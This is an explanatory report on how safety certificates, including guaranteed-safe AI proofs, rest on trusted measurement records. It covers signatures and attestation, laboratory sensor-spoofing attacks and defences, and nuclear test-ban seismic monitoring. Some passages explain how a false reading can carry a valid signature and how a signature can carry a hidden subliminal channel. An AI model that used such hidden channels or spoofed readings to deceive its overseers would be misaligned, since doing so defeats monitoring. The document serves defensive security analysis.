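# Tamper-evident records and hardware attestation as assumptions in safety certificates

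## How a safety certificate comes to depend on measurement records

A safety certificate is a proof, or a quantitative bound, showing that a system meets a safety specification if stated premises hold. Regulators require rigorous certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and some AI safety researchers want certificates of comparable strength for AI systems. Many of the premises are physical facts, such as that the pressure in a tank is below its limit, that a road is dry, or that a processor is running the program its operator declared. Mathematics alone cannot establish these facts, so someone has to measure them. Whoever later checks the certificate normally has only a measurement record, which is a stored sequence of sensor readings or events used as evidence about the world.

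Engineers protect measurement records in two ways. Tamper-evident designs make later changes detectable but don't prevent them, like numbering the pages of a ledger. Tamper-resistant designs make changes difficult, like keeping the ledger in a safe. Both depend on assumptions about keys, chips, people and sensors. The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must work as assumed for the certificate to be true. Some designers write theirs down. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a logging kernel for AI agents, lists the kernel, the hardware and a cryptographic assumption as trusted and the agent as untrusted. The list is usually longer for a physical system because it must include a sensor and whatever the sensor is mounted on.

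### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model; this may be a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. (In computer security a verifier is the party that checks a record or a device's report. That is the sense from here on.)

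The idea has some institutional support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded related work through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA (2025) described a pivot in the programme after several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations. The revised programme thesis includes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified artefacts.

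Measurements matter little when a specification concerns only a program's inputs and outputs ("the program never prints a stored password"), but they matter when it concerns outcomes ("no action of the system injures anyone"), because a proof about outcomes needs a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. Developers need measurements to fit that model to data. They also need them to set its starting conditions, since even a perfect theory of physics would leave open, for example, whether a given molecule is toxic to human cells as they actually are. The system itself needs measurements while it runs. In the paper's example of an autonomous vehicle, run-time monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and hand over to a backup system if they do not, so a false reading can leave the main controller in charge after those assumptions have failed.

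### From the model to the world

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) formalizes this gap. The paper is about an AI agent that must supply a machine-checkable proof before each action, but its definitions also apply here. Let w be a configuration of the world, s the recorded state, and ρ(w, s) the relation "s is a valid description of w". Let C(s) mean that the recorded state obeys the agreed constraints, and Safe(w) that the world is safe. Safe(w) follows from C(s) if two conditions hold. Fidelity requires ρ(w, s) to stay true as the world and the record change. Adequacy requires that ρ(w, s) and C(s) together imply Safe(w). The proof checker deals with C(s) and has no access to w. In the paper's example, the record shows a payment as within budget, but this does not establish that the service charged no further fees.

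Engineers of physical systems use the same scheme but often leave its assumptions unstated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. In their formulation, a guarantee about a model applies to the deployed system only when the assumptions linking the two are true. Assumptions about modelling made up 53.8% of the tags they assigned, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. They concluded that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. Assumptions about faults and tampering were rarer still, partly because the survey left out security papers. One of the explicit exceptions is a safety guarantee that holds provided that at most k measurements are missing from any window of m, a condition an engineer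 can at least test.

### One reading on its way to the verifier

For example, a pressure vessel's certificate might be valid as long as the gas inside stays below 10 bar. Suppose the true pressure at 14:05 is 8.2 bar. The gas bends a diaphragm, and a strain gauge turns the bending into a small voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, and a converter samples it and outputs a whole number between 0 and 4,095, where 4,095 represents 16 bar. Here the number is 2,099. Firmware multiplies it by a calibration constant, gets 8.20, and adds the gauge's identity, the time and a sequence number. A chip that holds a secret key signs this record. The gauge sends the signed record to a log, where it may stay for months before the verifier fetches it, checks the signature and compares 8.20 with 10.

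Digitisation adds very little error here, since one step of the scale is about 0.004 bar. The larger problem is that the chip signs the reading only after the diaphragm, amplifier, converter and firmware have produced it, so the signature does not protect any of those steps. A wrong reading can therefore carry a valid signature. This can happen if sediment blocks the pipe that leads to the diaphragm, the calibration drifts, or a contractor mounts the gauge on the neighbouring vessel. It can also happen through signal injection, in which an attacker makes a sensor report a false value by acting on its physical input or its analogue circuits.

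### Hashes, tags, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. For example, it can reduce a year of pressure readings to 32 bytes, and changing one digit in one reading gives a different 32 bytes. Log designers use hash functions to build hash chains and Merkle trees. A hash involves no secret, however, so an attacker who can rewrite the log can also compute the new digest. The old digest can be used to detect the change only if it is stored where the attacker cannot alter it.

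A message authentication code is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the receiver. For example, a control room that receives the reading "8.20 bar, 14:05" recomputes the tag and accepts the reading only if the two tags match. Since the control room could have made the tag itself, the tag is not evidence to an outsider that the reading is genuine.

A digital signature removes that limitation by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key for signing, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For example, an inspector abroad can confirm that the gauge's key signed "8.20 bar, 14:05" without being able to sign anything on the gauge's behalf.

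In remote attestation, a device sends a distant verifier a signed report of the programs it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the common challenge-and-response form. The verifier sends a nonce, which is an unpredictable number. On the device, a component isolated from the software under examination collects claims about that software, typically hashes of the code, and signs them together with the nonce, using an attestation key tied to the hardware. The verifier checks the signature, usually with the help of a manufacturer's endorsement of the key, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the claims with reference values for approved software. It then passes the result to whoever decides whether to rely on the device. For example, the control room sends 7F3A, and the gauge returns a signed report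 containing 7F3A and the hash of its approved firmware.

The nonce shows only that the device signed the claims after the verifier chose the number. The values inside may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues note. A device can measure its software at start-up, store the result, and sign it days later when a challenge arrives. Anyone who obtains the attestation key can forge the whole report. The protocol also does not cover the machine's location. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) makes this point about trusted execution environments, processor features that isolate a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Existing attestation can establish that such a processor is genuine, but not which organisation manages the machine, and hence who has physical access to it.

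### Seven premises between a valid signature and a safe vessel

Inferring "the vessel is in a safe state" from "the signatures verify" requires seven premises. This report divides them this way to compare the cases that follow. The division does not come from a standard, and others are possible.

| Premise | What must hold | In the pressure example | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key secrecy | Nobody outside the device has the signing key | No copy of the key left the factory | Hardware protection and careful manufacture |
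| Intended signer | Only the intended program on the intended device uses the key | Malware on the gauge cannot request signatures | Attestation |
| Freshness | The reading belongs to the time it claims and is not a replay | 8.20 bar is today's value, not last week's | Cryptography: nonces, signed times |
| Completeness | No entry is missing, in the middle or at the end | Three minutes above 10 bar are still in the log | Cryptography: sequence numbers, hash chains |
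| Placement | The sensor is on the thing it should measure | The gauge is on this vessel | Physical: seals, inspection |
| Sensing accuracy | The number lies within a stated error bound of the true quantity | True pressure is within 0.1 bar of 8.20 | Physical: calibration, shielding, a second sensor |
| Checking | Someone verifies the record, sees the same one as everybody else and acts on a discrepancy | An inspector reads the log and can shut the plant | People and institutions, with some help from cryptography |

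Cryptography helps most with freshness and completeness, but even there it is not sufficient by itself. If someone deletes the last hour of a hash-chained log, the rest is still a valid chain. The verifier can detect the deletion only by knowing how long the log should be or by holding a later digest. No technique of this sort reveals a reading that the gauge never took. Cryptography also makes it infeasible to compute the key from the signatures, but the key's secrecy must otherwise be assumed.

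Attestation provides evidence that a record came from the intended signer, but it relies on a second key, which raises the same questions as the first. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge a similar regress in manufacturing, where the keys that protect an attestation key on its way into a chip also need a secure origin. In practice, the regress ends at a locked room or a trusted manufacturer. Attestation also has to cover the right program. If it covers the signing chip but not the calibration firmware, a modified calibration constant produces false readings and the attestation report shows no fault.

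Placement and sensing accuracy are physical, so improving the protocol does not affect them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers may want to model sensors at the strictest level of their scale for world models, where a specification has to hold in every possible world. This seems too hopeful for accuracy. In some possible worlds somebody has moved the gauge or put a heater beside it, so an accuracy specification at that level would have to assume that nobody has moved or heated the gauge, and the certificate would still depend on that assumption.

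When all seven assumptions hold, the verifier knows the pressure in the vessel at 14:05 to within 0.1 bar. The rest of the certificate relies on the world model and the proof.

### What a failing premise does to the bound

Write H for harm and A for "all the premises hold". Harm occurs either with the premises intact or without them, so

P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A) ≤ P(H and A) + P(not A).

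The proof bounds only the first term. If that bound is one in a billion and one premise fails one time in a thousand, the sum is 0.001000001, or about one in a thousand. Another year of work on the proof could lower the first term to one in a trillion, and the total would still be about one in a thousand. With seven premises, the second term is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If each fails one time in a thousand, that sum is 0.7%.

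Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this argument for scientific assessments of catastrophic risk, with A standing for "the argument is sound". They used the exact form

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

and the same two inputs, one in a billion and one in a thousand. Their total, however, is just over one in a million. The difference is a third number: they supposed that even if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The ceiling of one in a thousand makes no assumption about what follows a failure. Anyone who wants the lower figure needs a reason to think that most failures are harmless. Their figure for flaws is not pessimistic, either, since they cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would face retraction if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones. *Judicial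 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, for which a physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Beside a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment contains an error, the exponent hardly matters.

The guarantee weakens as the proof covers more steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the proof covers n steps, one should believe that the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 0.37. At one step per second, that is less than three hours of operation. Keeping the bound at 0.999 over the same period would require an ε of about one in ten million. The formula also requires ε to bound the chance of failure at each step given that all the earlier steps went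 well. If ε is only an average rate for each step taken separately, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

### Why an attack has no fixed failure rate

For wear and tear, ε is a property of the gauge, and an engineer can estimate it by running a thousand gauges for a year and counting the broken ones. An attack is someone's decision, which depends on what the attacker knows, what the attack costs and what a false reading is worth at the time. Ten years without an attack may mean only that nobody had found the method or had a reason to use it. According to Sakurai, researchers disclosed practical physical attacks on current trusted execution environments in 2025. The processors were already vulnerable before the disclosure. A certificate can itself raise the rate of attacks, because a falsified entry is worth more when more decisions depend on the record.

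The attacker also chooses when the gauge fails. A worn gauge can fail at any pressure but mostly fails at safe ones, which could justify the third number in the calculation by Ord and colleagues. Someone who falsifies a gauge to hide an overpressure does it when the pressure is high, so harm given failure is close to certain and the total moves back up towards the ceiling.

Redundancy has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, the pair fails at a rate of at most 1/n². Two gauges that run the same firmware and share a cable do not fail independently if an attacker can reach the cable. An attacker who wants a false record needs only one of the seven premises to fail, so the record is only as secure as the premise that is easiest to break.

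A careful analyst can assign a probability to an attack, as insurers and intelligence services do, but that number is a judgement about particular people in particular circumstances. There is no justification for raising it to the power n as if it were a property of a component. Testing does not supply the missing rate either. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends evaluating safety models against attackers who target the observation channel as well as against fixed perturbations.

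Security engineers therefore state a threat model, a list of what the attacker can and cannot do, and try to prove the bound for every attacker who fits it. For example, the theorems of Ciliberto and colleagues hold for any agent, including malicious ones, under assumptions about the surrounding system. For the pressure vessel, a bound might cover everyone who can read and alter the network traffic but cannot enter the compound, which makes the fence part of the trusted base.

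## A verified braking controller and a signed but false speed reading

The whole safety proof for braking in front of an obstacle can fit in a paragraph because the control problem is simple. A car moves at speed v towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. The controller lets the car continue while v²/(2b) is less than d, and brakes fully as soon as v²/(2b) equals d.

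The proof relies on the quantity 2bd − v² staying constant during braking. Since d shrinks at the rate v and v shrinks at the rate b, the quantity changes at the rate 2b(−v) − 2v(−b), which is zero. If it was zero or more when braking began, 2bd ≥ v² holds until the car stops. Since v² is never negative, d never falls below zero, so the car stops at or before the obstacle.

Real controllers read their sensors at intervals. If the next reading comes after ε seconds and the car may accelerate at a rate A until then, the car must still be able to brake in time at the end of the interval. This requires 2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2vε). For a car that holds a steady 20 m/s and reads its sensors every tenth of a second, the extra term adds 2 m to the required distance, which is how far the car travels between readings. The figures below leave this term out.

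At 20 m/s and with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. Suppose the speed sensor reports 15 m/s and its chip signs that reading. Nobody has stolen the key, the approved firmware is running, and the record is fresh and complete. The controller verifies the signature, computes a stopping distance of 22.5 m and does not brake until the obstacle is that close. Full braking then reduces v² from 400 to 175, so the car hits the obstacle at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h. A correct reading during the last 22.5 m would not help, because the brakes are already fully applied.

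Careful designers allow for some sensor error. With an assumed bound of 0.5 m/s, the controller plans for 15.5 m/s, which raises the planned distance only to 24.0 m and lowers the impact speed to 12.6 m/s. A bound of 5 m/s would have prevented this collision, but a car with that bound and a correct reading of 20 m/s would have to start braking 62.5 m away. At the extreme, a controller could ignore the speed sensor and always assume the car's top speed. Its certificate would need no premise about the sensor, but if the top speed is 50 m/s, the car would have to keep 250 m clear at all times, which would make it useless in traffic.

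The crash does not disprove the theorem, which states that the car stops in time if the speed reading is within 0.5 m/s of the true speed, the distance reading is right and the brakes deliver b. The speed error was larger than 0.5 m/s, so the theorem did not guarantee that the car would stop in time on this drive. Sensing accuracy was the only one of the seven premises that failed, and a reviewer who rechecked every line of the proof would find no mistake.

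### Where a hybrid-systems proof keeps its sensor assumption

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with a computer that acts in discrete steps. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) studies the braking car in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about such systems. An engineer writes the car and its controller as one program in this language. The instruction x := 3 sets a variable to 3, and x := * sets it to any real value. A differential equation lets variables change continuously for an arbitrary time, as long as a stated condition holds. The test ?F lets a run continue if the formula F is true and discards the run otherwise.

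The formula [P]F means that F holds after every possible run of the program P. A safety claim then has the form

pre → [(ctrl; plant)*] post

where pre describes the permitted starting states, ctrl is one action of the controller, plant is the physical motion that follows, the star allows any number of repetitions, and post is the safety condition, here that the distance stays positive. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. It helps engineers build the proof and checks that each step follows from the rules.

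Xiang and colleagues point out that such programs usually have a single variable v for speed. The differential equation changes v and the controller reads the same v, so perfect sensing is an implicit assumption of the model. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found so few explicit sensing assumptions in their survey. Xiang and colleagues split the variable into a physical speed v_p and a sensed speed v_s, and add v_s := v_p at the start of each control cycle. This line makes the assumption explicit, so a reader can ask what supports it.

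An error bound is written as two instructions, v_s := * followed by ?(|v_s − v_p| ≤ 0.5). The first lets the sensor report any speed, and the second discards every run in which the report is more than 0.5 m/s off. The program therefore has no run in which the record shows 15 m/s while the car travels at 20 m/s, so that drive is not a counterexample to the theorem. KeYmaera X cannot check whether the sensor in a particular car stays within this bound.

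### What the relational analysis adds

Xiang and colleagues model an attack by replacing every assignment to the compromised sensor's variable with v_s := *. The attacker can choose a new value in each control cycle but cannot alter the physical motion directly or change how often the controller runs. They call a system robustly safe if the safety of the original program implies the safety of the attacked one. The braking car is not robustly safe against an attack on its speed sensor.

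The definition of robust safety compares the original program with the attacked one, so an analyst can sometimes prove that a system is robustly safe without a full safety proof for either program. Two programs are equivalent on a set of variables if every run of one has a matching run of the other in which those variables have the same values at the start and end of each control cycle. If the original and attacked programs are equivalent on all the variables in pre and post, the system is robustly safe, since any attacked run that ended in a crash would match a run of the original that also ended in a crash.

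To prove equivalence with an ordinary theorem prover, Xiang and colleagues merge the two programs into one. The merged program holds two copies of the car, one with a compromised sensor, which make the same choices between accelerating and braking and move for the same length of time. The prover then only has to show that the copies never diverge. Using KeYmaera X, they proved this for a car whose cabin thermometer is under attack. This method can help determine which sensors a certificate must trust. In this case, the trusted base can exclude the thermometer but must still include the speed sensor.

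Xiang and colleagues applied the method to the Boeing 737 MAX, a system that nobody could verify completely. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported that the nose was too high. On many aircraft the software used only one of the two available sensors, and in two fatal crashes a failed sensor triggered it repeatedly. Their model left the flight dynamics unspecified, but they could still show that the design was not robustly safe against a fault or attack on either sensor. Because the definition of robust safety is conditional, a car that crashes even with perfect sensors also meets it, so a certificate needs the ordinary safety proof as well.

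Xiang and colleagues repaired the braking car with three speed sensors and a vote, and proved the new design robustly safe as long as at most one sensor is compromised. The published voting rule for a similar design, an anti-lock braking system, checks for two exactly equal readings, but real sensors seldom agree to the last digit. Taking the median avoids this problem because, if one of the three readings is false, the median still lies between the two accurate readings or equals one of them. With readings of 19.9, 20.1 and 15 m/s, the controller would use 19.9 m/s. The premise is then that at least two of the three sensors are accurate to within 0.5 m/s, which is weaker than before but still a claim about the hardware and the attacker.

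### Laboratory evidence on misreporting sensors

Experiments with several types of sensor show that v_s := * is sometimes close to the truth. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested whether sound could falsify the output of accelerometers, the chips that measure acceleration in phones, cars and medical implants. They tested two chips of each of 20 models from five manufacturers. In a sound-isolated chamber, they placed an off-the-shelf speaker 10 cm from the stationary chip and played sound at about 110 decibels. Fifteen models (75%) produced fluctuating false readings that the team could shape for between a second and about half a minute. Thirteen (65%) produced steady false readings that the team could control indefinitely. The faults were in the amplifier and the filter, which process the signal before it could be signed.

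The effects were smaller for parts intended for vehicles. Trippel and colleagues list five Murata models as automotive. Three showed no effect, and the other two were off by at most 0.13 and 0.15 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²). A model from another maker, listed for car alarms and hill-start assistance, was off by up to 1.3 g. Even an error of 0.15 g could matter in a system that calculated speed only by adding up acceleration, because the speed would be wrong by 5 m/s after about 3.4 seconds. However, cars have other ways to measure speed, and producing the same sound level at 1 m in open air would take roughly a hundred times the acoustic power.

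Radio interference can have a similar effect, because the wires of an analogue sensor also act as an antenna. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) made consumer devices with microphones accept false audio from 1 to 2 m away. With less than 10 W of transmitted power, they also made implantable cardiac devices withhold pacing and deliver shocks at the same distance in free air. When they put the devices and their leads in a salt-water bath, which is closer to the conditions inside a body, the distance fell to about 5 cm. The distance at which the same equipment could be a threat therefore depends on where the sensor is.

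The closest match to the braking example is the wheel-speed sensor of an anti-lock braking system. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier physical demonstration in which an electromagnetic device near the wheel falsified the sensor's reading. An attacker needs access to the wheel at least once to install such a device. In the paper's own simulation of a car braking on ice, one rear sensor gave too low a speed reading and the car skidded off the road.

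*SoK*, by Yan, Shin and colleagues, adds lasers to the signals that researchers have used to influence or control sensor output. Up to 2019, all openly published experiments with this kind of sound and radio interference took place in laboratories. They show that signal injection is possible for particular parts under particular conditions, but not how often it happens on roads or in hospitals. The 75% and 65% figures also describe chips that were available by 2017. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) is more recent, but it classifies published attacks and does not repeat the measurements. It uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a case in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. For example, a planner given a false reading of 15 m/s will predict that the car can stop within 22.5 m, which would be correct if the car were travelling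 at that speed.

Some of these faults have direct remedies. Trippel and colleagues recommend amplifiers and filters with a wider operating range, and found that two changes to when the chip takes samples reduced the fluctuating errors. A designer who does not know which kind of interference to expect needs a more general method, and researchers have proposed three that use the physics of the sensor or of the whole system.

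### Random challenges to the sensor

PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues first presented in 2015, applies the idea of a nonce to a physical signal. It works for active sensors, such as radar and some magnetic wheel-speed sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back. At random moments the sensor changes its emission, for example by switching it off, and checks that the returning signal changes accordingly. If a signal still arrives while the sensor is emitting nothing, another source must be producing it.

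Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch the sensor or access its firmware, and that the measured object is genuine, which excludes tricks such as showing a camera a photograph on a screen. They also assume that the attacker's equipment needs some minimum time to react, since no physical device can respond instantly, but they set no limit on the attacker's computing power. An extended version of the method adds a period in which the sensor's signal is weak compared with the noise, so that an attacker takes longer to notice each challenge.

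Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, objected that a minimum reaction time is not enough. The attacker doesn't know only when the emission will change, and the sensor samples the returning signal at intervals rather than continuously. PyCRA therefore needs the attacker to be slow relative to the sampling interval, which the laws of physics do not guarantee. Shin and colleagues implemented PyCRA's checks on a medical drop counter, which monitors an infusion, and bypassed them completely with a low-cost microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts. Faster sampling or a longer period of weak signal may restore the defence against a given attacker, but the certificate then depends on an estimate of how fast that attacker's equipment is.

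Passive sensors, such as thermometers and the accelerometers in Trippel's experiments, emit nothing, so PyCRA cannot protect them. It could not protect the pressure gauge in the previous section either.

### Dynamic watermarking

In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) put the random signal into the controls, so the method also works with passive sensors. In the car, the controller would add tiny, secret random variations to its acceleration and braking commands, and a true speed reading would reflect their effects. One motivation was the Stuxnet worm, which recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values at an Iranian enrichment plant and replayed them in a loop while it drove the centrifuges to destructive speeds.

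In the simplest version, the true value x follows

x[t+1] = k·x[t] + c·(u[t] + e[t]) + w[t+1]

where u is the ordinary command, e the secret variation, w random disturbance, and k and c are known constants. Without e, anyone in control of the sensor could invent a series of disturbances with the right statistics, simulate a car and report the simulated speeds. No statistical test could distinguish that report from a genuine one. With e, the controller can calculate from each pair of reported values what the sensor implies about c·e + w, and run two checks. The average square of this remainder should equal the known variance of c·e + w. After subtraction of c·e, which only the controller knows, it should equal the variance of w.

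Let δ be whatever a false sensor adds to the remainder. Together the two checks force δ to be uncorrelated with e. The attacker can observe only the sum c·e + w and cannot separate its two parts, so δ must also be uncorrelated with w. The second check then forces the long-run average of δ² to be zero. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove this even when every sensor is false, where voting would be useless.

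The proof assumes that the controller and actuator are honest and keep e secret, that the equation and its constants are right, that the disturbances are Gaussian and that the network is secure. A car without air resistance keeps its speed when nobody brakes or accelerates, so k = 1. If its sensor always reports 5 m/s too little, the offset cancels out between one reading and the next, and δ is zero except at the step where the offset first appears. A report of 15 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s therefore passes both checks. The theorem that limits the difference between the reported and true values requires |k| < 1. Air resistance satisfies this requirement, but if k is 0.999, the attacker can maintain the offset by shifting each reading by only 0.005 m/s.

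The other difficulty is that detection takes time. An average over an unlimited period can be zero even if the sensor was badly wrong for a minute. Satchidanandan and Kumar describe tests over finite periods, which add some delay to keep the rate of false alarms acceptable. In the example, the false reading has to last only while the car travels from 40 m to 22.5 m before the obstacle, which takes 0.9 seconds. Watermarking seems better suited to a chemical plant or a centrifuge hall, where damage builds up over minutes or hours, than to an emergency stop.

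### Secure state estimation

The remaining method uses several sensors and a model of how the system moves. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked how many of p sensors an attacker can falsify, by any amount, before the system's true state becomes impossible to recover. The sensors do not have to be copies of each other, because the model relates speed to other measurements, such as a series of position readings.

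Their answer comes from comparing two possible states, say a car at 20 m/s and a car at 15 m/s. If at most 2q sensors would give different honest readings in the two states, those sensors can be divided into two groups of at most q. Falsifying the first group in one state can then produce exactly the same data as falsifying the second group in the other, and no calculation can distinguish the two cases. Recovering the true state despite q false sensors therefore requires that, for every pair of states, more than 2q sensors have different honest readings, so q must be less than half of p. With two speed sensors reading 20 and 15, the controller can detect a conflict but cannot resolve it, which also limits what Boeing's proposed comparison of two sensors could achieve.

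For almost all systems, in the technical sense of "almost all", the limit is as high as this argument allows, which is one false sensor out of three or four and two out of five. Practical designs can be exceptions. For example, a car may have three speed sensors and two distance sensors. If two states differ only in distance, only the distance sensors give different readings, so the condition 2 > 2q allows no false sensors. An attacker who falsifies one distance sensor can therefore leave the controller unable to determine how far away the obstacle is, even though the car has five sensors.

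Fawzi and colleagues assume a known linear model, noiseless measurements and a set of attacked sensors that stays the same during the calculation. The last assumption is reasonable if taking over another sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. Their optimal method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. A car with five sensors has only 32 possible sets to try, but the search is computationally hard for large systems, so they also give a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

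The condition that fewer than half of the sensors are false has the same problem as the two pressure gauges that shared a cable. Trippel and colleagues found that both copies of each accelerometer model responded to sound in the same way. Three copies side by side might therefore all give the same false reading, which the vote would accept. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the three speed sensors could use different physical mechanisms. Placing the sensors farther apart also helps, as with seismic stations whose coverage overlaps. A certificate that assumes at most one false sensor out of three should therefore explain why an attack on one sensor would not also affect another.

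## Seismic stations that monitor a nuclear test ban

Under a test ban, a seismometer may stand on the territory of the state it monitors. A car's owner wants the car's speed sensor to be accurate, but a state that has secretly tested a nuclear weapon wants the nearest seismometer to record nothing. That state also controls the station's power supply, the road to it and the ground around it.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this problem in the late 1970s, during negotiations to further limit underground testing. Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* describes the National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory that the laboratory fielded in less than 18 months. Another Sandia overview lists "downhole encryption for data authentication" among the laboratory's contributions. Placing the cryptographic equipment in the borehole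 with the seismometer protects the readings before they reach the surface, where the host state could access the cable.

A claim that nobody has tested a nuclear weapon depends on the absence of a seismic signal, whereas the pressure vessel's certificate needed a reading below 10 bar. A missing record can therefore undermine the test-ban claim as much as a false one.

### Simmons's host and monitor

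Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, described the laboratory's solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988), after nearly two decades of development. The host is the state where the station is located, and the monitor is the state that wants the data. Simmons assumes that each will deceive the other if it can.

When a station records a tremor, the monitor needs to know that the record came from its own instrument and that nobody has altered, repeated or delayed it. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, treats protection against these three changes as part of a message's integrity. Encrypting the record with a key known only to the instrument and the monitor would make it hard for the host to produce a convincing forgery. However, the host could not read the data leaving its territory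 and, as Omura explains in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990), might suspect that the seismometer was also sending back the results of spying.

The record therefore has to stay readable, with a message authentication code attached. But anyone who can check such a code can also forge one. If the host receives the secret key, it can invent records. The monitor also has the key, so if it accuses the host before the United Nations, the host can reply that the monitor invented the evidence.

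The design uses public-key signatures instead. In Omura's account, a tamper-proof module in the seismometer signs each block of data, and the station sends the block to both states and perhaps to a United Nations site. They can all read the block and check its signature, but the host cannot forge a signature because the private key never leaves the module.

One weakness remains if the monitor built the module, since it may have kept a copy of the key. Simmons's final scheme combines two or more authentication channels so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. With two states, each supplies a signing module, and a record is valid only if it carries both signatures. Forging a record requires all the parties to collude. Nor can one state discredit the records by leaking its key, because the other state still relies on its own key.

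| Protection of the record | Can the host read it? | Who could forge it alone? | Would it convince an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key shared by instrument and monitor | No | The monitor | No |
| Authentication code with the same shared key | Yes | The monitor | No |
| Authentication code with the key also given to the host | Yes | Either state | No |
| One signature, from a module the monitor built | Yes | The monitor, if it kept the key | Only one who trusts the monitor |
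| Two signatures, from one module per state | Yes | Neither state | Yes, unless the states colluded |

The host's module could still refuse to sign an inconvenient record. That would leave a gap rather than a forgery.

### A hidden channel in the signature

Being able to read the data doesn't fully protect the host, because an authentication code or signature looks like random digits and can carry a hidden message. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons describes the trade-off for a message with r bits of authentication. A forger who guesses those bits has a 1 in 2ʳ chance of success. If the designer uses l of the bits to send a hidden message to a chosen receiver, r − l bits remain for authentication. The visible data stay the same, and under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying algorithm.

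For example, with r = 32 and l = 12, the forger's chance rises from about one in 4.3 billion to one in a million, which the monitor might well accept. A station that sends one record a second would leak about 130 kilobytes a day, more than enough for a list of aircraft movements near the station if someone had hidden a suitable sensor in the equipment.

Public-key signatures have the same weakness when the method uses a fresh random number for each signature. Each message then has many valid signatures, and the module can convey information by choosing among them. The host can require a method that allows only one valid signature per message. Alternatively, the two states can generate the random number jointly, through a protocol that hides it from the host but prevents the module from choosing it freely. The host cannot supply the number itself, because in the common methods anyone who knows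 it can compute the private key.

### What Simmons assumes at the start

Simmons assumes that a data acquisition system exists and that deception is possible only in the data, through forgery, modification, retransmission or similar means. Given those assumptions, he could reasonably call the technical solution complete. The scheme handles replayed records, and it divides the assumption that keys stay secret so that no state has to trust another's key.

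The assumption does not cover most of the physical station. The seismometer still has to be in the agreed borehole and in firm contact with the rock, its output has to follow the motion of the ground, and the agreed program has to pass that output to the signing module. The assumption also does not cover records that the station never makes, and the scheme does not settle what the states will do about a record they have all accepted as genuine.

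### From recommendations to working stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the problem from two states to many. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) describes the treaty's International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations when complete. Of these, 170 are seismic, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 measure radioactive particles or gases.

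US laboratories had already built a public-key system for treaty data, and such a system suits an agreement with many members. It could sign about five short messages a second, according to the Department of Energy's newsletter Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies (1993). Before signing, it added a header with a frame count, the station's identity and the state of its tamper alarm. If the alarm went off, the system could destroy its private key and continue with a backup key, so that an attacker could not cut off the data by disturbing the equipment. However, records signed with the backup key come from a station that someone may have opened, so the reader has to decide how far to trust them.

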